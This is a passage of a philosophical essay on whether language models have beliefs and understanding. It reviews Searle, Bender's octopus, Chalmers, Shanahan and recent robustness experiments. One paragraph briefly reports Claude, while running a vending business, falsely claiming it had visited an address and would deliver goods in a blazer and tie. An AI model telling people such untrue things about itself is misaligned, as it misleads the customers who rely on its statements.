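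Congdon also objects that ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, even though ELIZA and a language model seem to differ in kind. Whether ELIZA has this quasi-desire depends on the scheme of interpretation. Something that wanted to know more about a patient would use what it found out, and ELIZA hardly did. If a scheme attributes a quasi-desire for knowledge to a program merely because it asks questions, the scheme is at fault, and it would help if Chalmers said more about which schemes are suitable.

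Another objection is that the prefix "quasi-" makes models sound more uniform than they are. A model may behave just like a believer in one setting and very strangely in another, whereas "quasi-belief" suggests a state that always lacks the same one or two features of human belief. Shevlin recalls that Anthropic once had its model Claude run a vending-machine business in the company's offices. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person, and said that it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods to customers. It is unclear whether Claude quasi-believed that it had a body, because it said things that a person with a body might say but could not act on them.

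Chalmers partly answers this. He thinks that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour, and that a model lacks the quasi-belief where it is too inconsistent. So he could deny that the shopkeeper quasi-believed anything about its body. That is reasonable, but the word "quasi-belief" doesn't specify where the consistent core ends. A longer attribution that states its limits is much safer to rely on, such as "The agent quasi-believes what the documentation says about file locations, at least in short runs."

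### "Functional" beliefs

People who write about AI systems also speak of a model's "functional" emotions or preferences. Like "quasi-", the word means different things depending on the speaker's theory of mind, though it sounds modest.

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays in a larger system, so for them a functional belief is a belief. Someone who thinks that belief also requires consciousness may use "functional belief" for a state that plays this role without being a belief. Two researchers could therefore agree that a model has functional beliefs when one means that it has beliefs and the other means that it doesn't.

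Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that functionalists can't determine whether an AI system has beliefs until they specify the role a state must play to count as a belief. If everyday psychology defines that role, the Smallville characters seem to have beliefs. If a finished science of the human mind defines it, they may not, because their internal workings differ so much from those of humans.

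Anyone who uses the word therefore needs to say which function they mean. "The agent has a functional preference for short solutions" could mean that it picks the shorter of two solutions that both pass the tests, that it will spend extra steps shortening a solution that already works, or that it will protest when someone asks for a longer one. An agent might do the first and neither of the others. Once we know which of these the speaker means, "functional" adds nothing that we need.

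### Lean belief and the charge of triviality

Grzankowski and his co-authors, including Shevlin, want to say that language models may have beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense. They claim only that an undemanding theory of belief, such as Fodor's, is plausible, not that they know it is correct. If a model satisfies the theory, they think we may say that it has beliefs, provided we make clear that this is the sense we mean. They see that this threatens to make the attribution trivial. If "belief" means whatever satisfies certain conditions, then any model that satisfies them has "beliefs", and anyone could show in the same way that a bicycle has beliefs by choosing easier conditions.

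Grzankowski and colleagues reply that Fodor's conditions are not arbitrary. Even if his theory is incomplete as an account of human belief, which may also involve self-awareness and emotion, his conditions could still pick out a simpler kind of state, which they call *F-belief*, that is objectively real and mental in its own right. A model with F-beliefs would share that kind of state with us.

F-belief at least has conditions that a system can fail, so the term is not just a name for whatever a model happens to have. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature, and one might say it represents the room as too cold, truly or falsely. The strip also has causal powers, but very few of the generalisations of everyday psychology are true of it. It doesn't draw conclusions from the temperature or try another way of heating the room when the furnace breaks down. The settings-file agent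 would also fail if nothing inside it stood for the file's location, or if whatever did had no effect on its commands.

Whether a model qualifies depends mostly on the requirement that everyday psychology be "largely" true of its states, and "largely" is vague. Models fit the generalisations about acting on beliefs better than the ones about keeping beliefs from one day to the next, so people can get the verdict they want by choosing which to stress. It would be fairer to list the required generalisations before looking at the results.

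F-belief has conditions that a system can fail, but that isn't enough to make it a real kind. "Objects within a mile of the Eiffel Tower" also has clear conditions that many things fail, but the things that meet them have little else in common. By contrast, once we know that an animal can see, we can expect a trade-off in its eyes between sensitivity in dim light and fineness of detail, whichever type of light-sensitive cell it has. This trade-off isn't part of the definition of vision, and we learned about it by studying eyes.

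To show that F-belief is a real kind, Grzankowski and colleagues would similarly need to find facts that hold of F-beliefs in people, animals and language models and that don't follow from Fodor's three conditions. For example, people, animals and models might all rely on a false belief for longer when it has supported many other conclusions, or make similar mistakes when two sources conflict. If researchers found several such regularities, it would be reasonable to say that people and models share a kind of state. If they looked hard and found none, F-belief would still be a clear and usable label, but the claim that it names a mental kind would be unsupported.

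Their description of F-belief as "genuinely mental" doesn't help with this. "Genuinely" probably rules out states that only resemble mental ones, and Owen thinks the agent has just such a state. He can accept that the agent had an F-belief about folder A, and that F-beliefs are a real kind, and still deny that it believed anything by arguing that belief requires more. He then has to name the missing condition and show that the programmer meets it.

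## Denials that name a missing condition

Philosophers and linguists have proposed several conditions that the programmer meets and the agent supposedly doesn't. Most of them concern understanding or meaning, but each bears on what Owen can say about folder A. Each has to meet the same requirements as any other criterion, so "real" and "genuine" don't help state it.

### Searle's Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in strings of characters, and he follows the rules to choose other strings to pass back. The rules are good enough that his replies read like a native speaker's. Searle thought it obvious that he would not understand a word of the conversation. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that running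 a program can't be enough for understanding.

Someone could in principle run the settings-file agent by hand too, because the network's computation is all arithmetic. A model with seventy billion weights needs roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token. A person doing one a second without sleeping would need over 4,000 years to produce a single token.

The best-known objection is the *systems reply*. The man in the room does the job of a processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand anything. If something there understands Chinese, it is the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply point out that he has no idea what the last conversation was about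 if we ask him in English, but gives a detailed answer if we ask in Chinese. What he can tell us in English is therefore a poor guide to everything going on in him. This blocks Searle's inference that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't, but it gives no reason to think that the system does.

Cappelen and Dever think we should ignore Searle's Chinese room. In their view, a few theorists' reactions to a strange story count for nothing against billions of exchanges in which users find that ChatGPT understands them. They also list things ChatGPT can do and the room can't, such as writing code and planning holidays. But Searle's story already allows the room as much good behaviour as anyone likes, so he could add these abilities to the rulebook. His argument is about whether good answers are enough for understanding, and more examples of good answers can't settle that.

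Searle himself required a system to have causal powers equivalent to those by which brains produce understanding. This is a poor criterion because it uses the word "understanding" to say which powers matter. No conversation could test it, and we count people and animals as meeting it only because we already assume that they understand. If a biologist identified the power, perhaps some chemical process, the condition would have content, and we could ask why understanding needs it.

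Searle also observed that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. A simulation of an adding machine does add, however, so the argument depends on whether understanding is more like wetness or more like addition. If understanding an error message means being able to tell which change would fix the fault, it looks like addition, because a program that simulates a programmer picking the right change has itself picked that change. If it means having a certain experience, it may be more like wetness, but then Owen's missing condition is consciousness.

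### Borrowed meaning

Searle distinguished *intrinsic* from *derived* intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. The word "milk" on a shopping list has derived intentionality, since it is about milk only because the people who write and read such lists take it that way. The shopper's thought that she is out of milk has intrinsic intentionality, since it is about milk whether or not anyone interprets it. Owen could say that the agent's states are like the word on the list, and are about folder A only because we interpret them that way.

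One way to test this is to remove the interpreters. A shopping list in an empty kitchen does nothing, but the agent, running overnight with nobody watching, still opens the folder that the documentation names and looks elsewhere when the folder is empty. Owen may answer that a thermostat's metal strip also bends when nobody is watching, and that having effects is not the same as being about something. That is fair, but he then has to say what else being about something requires, which the theories of belief try to do.

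He might instead mean that the agent's states get their content from the people who wrote its training text. But the programmer's belief also came from documentation that someone else wrote, in a language she learned from other people. Dennett argued that our brains get their purposes from natural selection, so if a state is disqualified because its content comes from elsewhere, our own states are disqualified too.

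### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form (strings of text, without the things they describe) can't learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in his place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can make out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

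The story implies that such systems will fail at tasks such as giving advice about bears and sticks, but today's chatbots readily give it. Although they have read far more than two islanders' small talk, including a great deal about bears, their ability to give this advice suggests that text can supply more of what the octopus lacked than the story allows.

The story depends on two conditions: a speaker must have observed the things she talks about, and she must be able to pick them out if shown them. Cappelen and Dever reply that people constantly fail both. Nobody alive has observed Plato, and Saul Kripke pointed out that someone can be quite wrong about who Gödel was and still be talking about Gödel.

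The settings-file agent does better than the octopus on the picking-out test, at least with files. A file is data, so the agent can open two candidates and tell which one holds the settings. It therefore passes the test for the object Ruth and Owen are arguing about, though without a camera it would fail the test for sticks.

In a 2021 paper that made the phrase "stochastic parrots" famous, Bender and colleagues put more weight on communicative intent. They held that a language model's text has no such intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that this conclusion follows. A network might learn to represent what writers want and think because doing so helps it predict what they write, and post-training rewards it for answers that people prefer. An experimenter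 could look for a model of the reader by testing whether the agent explains the file's new location to a colleague who hasn't seen the log but omits the explanation for one who has.

Even if the agent lacked communicative intent, that would be a bad reason to deny that it had a belief about folder A. A squirrel that hides a nut doesn't intend to communicate anything, but it may still believe the nut is there.

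### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the requirement for intentions more fully in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think unambiguous words need intentions too, because any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages and something must determine which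 one the speaker is using.

A small child has no concept of a linguistic convention, so she would fail this condition if it required thoughts about conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only *implicit* attitudes. Sita implicitly intends to speak of the mammal if she has an internal representation of that kind of animal and a thought containing that representation explains why she says "bat". Children meet this condition, and it is definite enough that someone who could look inside a speaker could check it.

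Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from the way models work that no model could meet this condition, rather than testing a particular one. One of their reasons is that a model encodes the letters b-a-t as the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever bat the text is about. But this is true only of the first step. Attention brings in information from earlier words, so further into the network the vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves differs from the vector for "bat" in a sentence about cricket. Experimenters could investigate whether this difference plays the same role as Sita's two concepts by swapping one vector for the other and seeing whether the model goes on to write about the animal or cricket.

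They also point out that the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its vectors as standing for words. But nerve impulses from the ear carry no label of their origin either, and we still understand speech. They add that models choose each token partly by chance, whereas Sita's alternative wordings would all express the same thought. But an engineer can switch this randomness off, and it would be strange if that setting determined whether the output meant anything.

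Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model's words can get their reference from the community whose text it learned from. In their example, as adapted by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that her words are about Peano, but they add, following Kripke, that she must intend to use the name as her source did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has no such intention.

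They also criticise an earlier proposal by Cappelen and Dever that a name can refer to whatever was the main source of the information behind it. On that proposal, a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be talking about a famous boxer. This is a good objection to letting the main source determine what a name refers to. It suggests that reference depends on whether the model keeps track of which Muhammad the conversation is about, which is again a question about its internal states.

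If the outputs mean nothing, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain why people learn so much from them. Their answer, which is close to Mallory's make-believe, is that users pretend a competent speaker wrote the text and so give it an *ersatz* meaning, as a walker might with letters that an ant happened to trace in the sand. This is less plausible for an agent's commands, because a command to list folder A makes the computer list folder A whether or not anyone pretends.

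In any case, Owen can't use their conclusion to show that the agent had no belief. They infer a lack of meaning from a lack of intentions and beliefs, so anyone who doubts that the agent lacks beliefs will reject the argument.

### Names that nobody has used before

A milder view is that a model's text has meaning, but all of that meaning comes from the people who wrote the training data. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view *bibliotechnism*. On this view, a language model is a technology for passing on what people have already said, like a library or a printing press, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied page of a Shakespeare biography is about Shakespeare because the biographer was writing about him, and the photocopier doesn't need beliefs for the page to have that meaning.

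Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think that bibliotechnists can explain this. A program that swaps a random name into an existing sentence might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful. The name comes from one text and the structure from another. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model similarly inherits the intelligibility of its training text, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

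Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if people had used the same English sentences with very different meanings, training would have produced the same weights. A model therefore responds to the statistics of its text and not to what the text means. This seems right, but a photocopier would also have produced the same copies, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning.

Newly coined names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and then state facts about them using the name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training data if no text there had used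 it for him.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four other groups of people whose intentions might supply the reference:

- The raters who scored the model's answers in post-training. But a model without this training could probably coin names too.
- The developers, who might have intended its words to refer, as a thermometer's maker intends each reading to stand for a temperature. But another team could have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are.
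- The user, who might intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random process could have generated the same prompt.
- The readers. But readers can find a meaning in almost anything, including marks that the wind leaves in sand.

If a model has its own intentions, it can introduce a name just as people do, and an interpretationist may already think that it has such intentions. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count coined names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They also have some sympathy for the alternative view that most of a model's text inherits its meaning but its new names refer to nothing.

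The strength of this evidence depends on whether the choice of Robespierre was already fixed when the name first appeared. "Marion Starlight" might have begun as a name for nobody in particular, with each later sentence ruling out more people. An experimenter could test this by restarting the model many times from just after the name and recording whom the name ends up referring to. If Danton and Marat appear as often as Robespierre, the choice wasn't yet fixed, and it is harder to say that the model introduced the name intending to refer to Robespierre.

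Coding agents often make up names. The settings-file agent might save a backup called "settings_old" and restore it later. The file system's rules connect that name to the file, and would do so even if random keystrokes had produced it. So a new name can identify a file without an intention behind it, although we may still need an intention to explain why the agent restored that file and not another.

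### Senses and a body

The octopus has never seen the islands, and many critics think sensory contact with the world is the main thing models lack. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out their argument in two premises, that language models lack sensory capacities and that genuine thought requires them. Without "genuine", the condition is that nothing can think unless it can sense, or once could.

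Whether a model meets this condition depends on what counts as sensing. Chalmers separates three things that usually go together: input from the outside world, sensory experience and picture-like representation. If input is enough, text counts and every chatbot meets the condition. If sensing requires experience, Owen's condition again requires consciousness.

We can't learn from people and animals whether the condition is necessary, because they all meet it. Chalmers knows of no human being who has lacked every sense from birth, including the bodily ones, and he thinks such a person would very probably never develop the ability to think. He argues from imagined cases instead. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a man who comes into existence floating in the air, with his sight blocked and his limbs held apart so that they can't feel one another. Avicenna thought this man would still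 affirm that he existed. The floating man has senses he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines a *pure thinker* that has no senses or imagery. It still judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

We seem able to conceive of a pure thinker, so Chalmers takes one to be possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. One theory that might rule it out is that all concepts consist partly of sensory material. He finds this plausible for "red" but not for "two".

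Chalmers admits that his case isn't conclusive, and an opponent may say that he has only imagined a device that prints proofs. Being able to conceive of something is weak evidence about what it requires. People who knew no chemistry, for example, could conceive of water without hydrogen. But the opponent still has to explain why arithmetic would need eyes, ears or skin, and the usual examples of colours and pains don't show why it would.

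Chalmers accepts that a thinker without senses couldn't fully grasp "red" or "loud". It could think about Barack Obama only as whoever fits some description, unless it received text and could pick up the name from other speakers, as most of us did. These limits may make little difference to how well a model answers questions. Chalmers reports that GPT-4 scored about the same on standardised tests with and without the ability to process images, and that models trained only on text arrange colours in nearly the same way as models also trained on images.

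A folder on a disk has no colour or smell. The programmer may see an icon on her screen, but a blind colleague can know just as well where the file is. So even if some thoughts need the senses, Owen has no obvious reason to think that a belief about folder A is one of them. The demand for a body has a similar weakness. Cappelen and Dever note that many people believe in gods who know things without having bodies. Whether or not such gods exist, this suggests that the idea isn't contradictory.

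### Shanahan's condition

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) thinks that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately in the light of evidence from that world, a condition that systems can meet by degrees. When he asks whether a system "really" has beliefs, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the system. He isn't assuming that there is a hidden fact to find.

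In Shanahan's example, Alice asks Bob and a simple chatbot called BOT which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob could check this in a book or ask someone who knows. The model inside BOT only produces likely continuations of text, and Shanahan says that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words does not amount to knowing where Burundi is. He thinks BOT as a whole, including the program that manages the conversation, is at least the right sort of thing to have beliefs. But he denies that it has them, because it has no means of checking its answers.

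He finds talk of belief more compelling if a system regularly consults a source such as Wikipedia, and less problematic still if it describes a picture, finds out whether the description is true and learns from its mistakes. Most image models of the time did nothing of the kind and might have output "dog" because the picture contained a kennel. SayCan, a robot of the same period, used a language model to suggest steps for jobs such as clearing up a spill, and a separate component used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were feasible. If the model suggested fetching a sponge and there was no sponge, the robot could do something else.

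Cappelen and Dever object that many people are too dogmatic to update their beliefs properly but still have beliefs. This is hardly fair to Shanahan, who requires a general ability to update, not that it be used every time. Even a very dogmatic person will look elsewhere if their keys aren't in the drawer. Cappelen and Dever also describe a case in which ChatGPT does update. A user tells it that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and ChatGPT is 99.9 per cent confident that a marble drawn at random is red. When the user adds that the drawn marble is small, ChatGPT's confidence falls. But it had only the user's word for this and could not look in the bag.

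The settings-file agent could find out that the documentation was wrong by looking, without being told. So by Shanahan's condition, "believed" fits the agent's state about folder A much better than it fits BOT's answer about Burundi.

Current agents that run tests, search the web and read screenshots meet the condition for many subjects, but not all. An agent may stop looking for a file in a folder after one listing shows the folder is empty, yet keep repeating an outdated claim about a software library because it never runs the code that would refute it. Shanahan's condition therefore makes more sense applied to an agent's beliefs about a particular subject, such as where files are, than to the agent as a whole.

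Shanahan also thinks that human talk of belief rests on a way of life we share with the people who taught us to speak, which tools don't supply. If having a belief required this, dogs would have none, because they never learn to talk, yet they will stop digging where there is no bone. But Shanahan mainly wants to know when a sentence that a machine generates expresses a belief, and that may well require more than a dog needs to believe something about a bone. If so, the agent's sentence "The file isn't in A" might not express a belief, even though its search of the project is enough to credit it with one.

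In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggested that we can use ordinary mental words for the character a chatbot plays without taking them literally of the model. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot that says it has thought of an object need not have settled on one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. The same doubt applies to Marion Starlight. In a short 2024 note, Shanahan complained that readers had taken *Talking About Large Language Models* for a reductionist attack on the models, a position he doesn't hold. He said he was concerned with the use and misuse of words, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein, and not with metaphysics.

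### Two kinds of origin argument

Owen may feel that these tests of what the agent can do miss the point, since we know how it came to produce its text. Grzankowski and colleagues divide such origin arguments into two kinds. A *superfluity* argument is that a system's training or mechanism already explains its behaviour, so we don't need to add a mental state to the explanation. An *exclusion* argument is that the training or mechanism is of the wrong kind for the system to have the mental state.

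An exclusion argument has to show both that a condition is necessary and that the system fails to meet it. Bender and colleagues' argument from the training data is weak on the second point, because models may have learned to represent a reader's mind without anyone teaching them to. The argument that models can't feel pain because they have no bodies is weak on the first point. A language model clearly has no body, but people dispute whether pain requires one.

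Sometimes the history itself is supposed to be the missing condition. Chalmers mentions a thought experiment of Peter Unger's that challenges this view. Suppose someone has lost all her senses but can still think, and an exact duplicate of her comes into existence, never having had senses. If thinking requires a past with senses, the duplicate has no thoughts, even though its later behavior would not distinguish it from the original. Some philosophers accept this, but we can't use such a criterion to predict what a system will do. If Owen means instead that the agent's history prevented it from acquiring some ability, he should test for that ability.

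A superfluity argument works only if accepting the non-mental explanation means rejecting the mental one, and the non-mental explanation is the better of the two. "It only predicts the next word" doesn't clearly meet either condition.

As the example of the programmer's nerve cells showed, explanations at different levels can both be true without competing. Some philosophers think that mental and physical explanations do compete, because physical causes are enough to produce every movement, but their argument would count against the programmer's beliefs as well as the agent's. The training objective doesn't compete with reasoning either. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting the next word covers many different tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a small exercise in logic, so a network might learn some logic by practising prediction,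 though it might also just memorise a very common sentence.

Simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. The non-mental explanation is simpler, since it posits no beliefs, but Ruth's attribution predicts which folder the agent would open, whereas "It predicted the next word" would fit the log just as well if the agent had opened folder C or written a soup recipe. A critic may answer that the next-word explanation does predict that a model will fail when someone changes small details of a familiar problem. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns, which a system that predicts the next word may or may not do.

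Owen could apply this by saying that the agent listed folder A because thousands of projects in its training data keep their settings in a folder with that name. He would still be arguing from origin, but he would be specifying which part of the training produced the behaviour. The test with altered documentation could refute his explanation, which also competes with Ruth's.

Superfluity arguments work best against reports of experience, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that here the two explanations plausibly do compete. Human writing is full of people saying that they are sad, tired or in pain, so a network trained to continue it will write "I feel sad" in suitable places whether or not it feels anything. How far a report supports the claim that the system has experiences depends on this ratio:

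> P(report, if the system has experiences) ÷ P(report, if it has none)

A system's report of experience is good evidence if the system would be much more likely to produce it with experience than without. A system trained on human reports would probably produce the report either way, so the report is weak evidence of experience. This doesn't show that the system has no experience. If developers have trained a chatbot to deny that it feels anything, its denials are equally weak evidence.

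The same reasoning applies to an agent that writes "I understand the error", and Owen is right to give that sentence little weight. The agent's choice of folder is much better evidence. A network can learn from its training data how people talk about understanding, but that data can't contain a change someone makes to this project's documentation this afternoon. If the agent keeps opening the right folder as the documentation changes, it must be using what it has just read.

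## Behavioural experiments on understanding

Changing the documentation and watching which folder the agent opens tests what the agent believes. Owen could accept the result and still say that the agent didn't understand the error message, because it may have learned which edits usually follow such a message without knowing what causes the fault. Ruth can check this by giving it the same fault reported in different words, and then a different fault reported in almost the same words. If it repairs the first but makes the same edit for the second, Owen has a good argument that doesn't depend on the word "really".

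### The robustness argument

Grzankowski and colleagues set out the general form of this argument. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests that other teachers set. The tutor had concluded that she understood arithmetic, and now wonders whether she memorised the answers to questions he had used before. Applied to an AI system, the argument is:

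1. A system that understands something should succeed across the tasks for which that understanding is enough.
2. This system fails some of those tasks.
3. So understanding is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that it understands.

This argument meets the four requirements for a criterion, mainly because anyone who makes it has to name the further tasks. A quick test could disprove "it will make the same edit if we change the fault and keep the wording", whereas "it doesn't really understand the message" is compatible with any log.

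The first premise is too strong if it means that a system that understands never fails, since good programmers sometimes misread error messages. How strongly a failure counts against understanding depends on how much more likely it is without understanding. Suppose a system that understands a type of fault would mishandle one new case in ten, and a system that has only memorised repairs would mishandle six in ten. Each failure then multiplies the odds against understanding by 6 (0.6 ÷ 0.1), and each success multiplies the odds in favour by 2.25 (0.9 ÷ 0.4). On these figures, three failures and seven successes in ten unrelated cases would leave the odds roughly where they started, so someone who reports only the failures leaves out evidence that could cancel them.

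### Models that define a concept and misapply it

The best-known recent experiment of this kind comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). The paper begins by arguing that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so a few questions are enough to reveal her misunderstanding.

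They put this formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* for which the following holds of every interpretation *f* that a human might have:

> If f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has therefore understood the concept. The same inference fails for a model if it can misunderstand in ways that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has *Potemkin understanding* when it answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

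Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts by classifying examples, producing new ones under constraints, and editing given ones. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. When models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks, and misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55 because it is scaled so that guessing scores 1.

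In another test, each model produced an example or non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out long working before it answers), did so only 2 per cent of the time, yet it failed about half of the editing tasks. A model can therefore agree with itself and still be wrong, so self-contradiction isn't the only sign of missing understanding.

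The weak point of this experiment is the comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they based this on examples and did not give people the same tasks. A student may be able to define a Shakespearean sonnet perfectly but unable to write a line of iambic pentameter. The paper's formal framework also does not distinguish slips from misunderstanding. If one wrong answer is enough to make *f* differ from *f\**, then a poet who miscounts syllables once counts as misunderstanding the haiku.

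Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, apply the same design to newer models and to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. *PotARCin* adds five other uses of the rule:

- writing a program that carries it out
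- saying which of five pairs follow it
- making up a new pair
- repairing a faulty pair
- working back from a finished grid to one that could have produced it

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved between 84 and 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way. These three models and two weaker ones each managed all five other uses on between 21 and 58 per cent of those puzzles, but on only 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new puzzles.

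Some of this drop follows from requiring success on all five uses. A solver that managed each use 85 per cent of the time, with independent failures, would manage all five on 44 per cent of puzzles (0.85⁵). *PotARCin* reports such a baseline. Many of the failures also vary between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

More interestingly, models often contradicted a rule they had already written correctly as a program. This would be very odd in a person, but each use took place in a fresh conversation, so the model judging the five pairs did not have the program in its context. If "it" refers to the entity in one conversation, two conversations that disagree are more like two pupils from one school than one pupil who contradicts herself. The result still counts against saying that the *model*, as opposed to one instance of it, understands the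 rule.

### Familiar puzzles without the trick

Other experimenters take a puzzle that was probably in the models' training data and change its right answer. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

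Nine models, again including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9 per cent of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. A hundred people scored 50.5 per cent on the originals and 80.5 per cent on the altered ones. In 90.8 per cent of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

To test whether the models were relying on memory, the experimenters gave each one the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. Models did better on the riddles they had memorised and worse on altered versions of those riddles. This would be expected if they were often recalling answers, and it is hard to explain if they worked each answer out from the question.

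No model in *The Riddle Riddle* ran in a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for a definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) suggests that this matters. Eleven models showed the same sharp drop on its 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, and prompts that made them think in structured steps reliably narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The models in *The Riddle Riddle* also differed from one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91 per cent over both kinds of riddle, compared with 66 per cent for people, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. The results therefore support claims about a particular model in a particular mode better than a general claim that models don't understand riddles.

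### Changed numbers and false premises

Two earlier studies made this method popular. In 2023, Tomer Ullman found that a model could pass standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs but fail slightly changed versions. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues made similar changes to 100 school arithmetic problems in a test called GSM-Symbolic, where adding one clause cut some models' accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

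Part of this effect has since disappeared in better models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that, on the same 100 problems, the stronger models mostly coped with changes of format and wording. Distracting context caused a collapse in only one model, the small GPT-4o mini. Models handle changes to a problem's content less well. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that such changes still lower accuracy, most when combined with other alterations, and the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) found drops in frontier models on altered competition mathematics.

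*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic to test whether the original drops in accuracy were statistically significant for each model, and whether larger numbers in the altered problems had an effect of their own. If larger numbers caused the drops, the experiment would have measured how well models multiply. A child can know which two numbers to multiply and still get 387 × 46 wrong.

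Some of the largest recent effects come from giving a system false information. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models as scientific agents over several turns. When the data or statistics were faulty, the models' accuracy fell by 34 to 53 percentage points, but their progress through the steps of the task hardly changed. GPT-5.6 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 on the clean tasks (96.4 against 94.8 per cent), but its accuracy fell more when a task began from an invalid premise.

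The settings-file agent did better than this in one respect, since it abandoned the documentation's false claim. But an empty folder is hard to miss. A stricter test would put an old copy of the file in folder A, so that the agent's first edit appeared to work and only the test result revealed a problem.

### Competence and performance

A system can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with the ability it is meant to test. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who is drunk makes grammatical mistakes even though she still knows the grammar. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply this distinction to language models. Grzankowski and colleagues report that Millière and Rathkopf mention extra task demands, limits on computation and interference between internal mechanisms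 as possible causes of failure.

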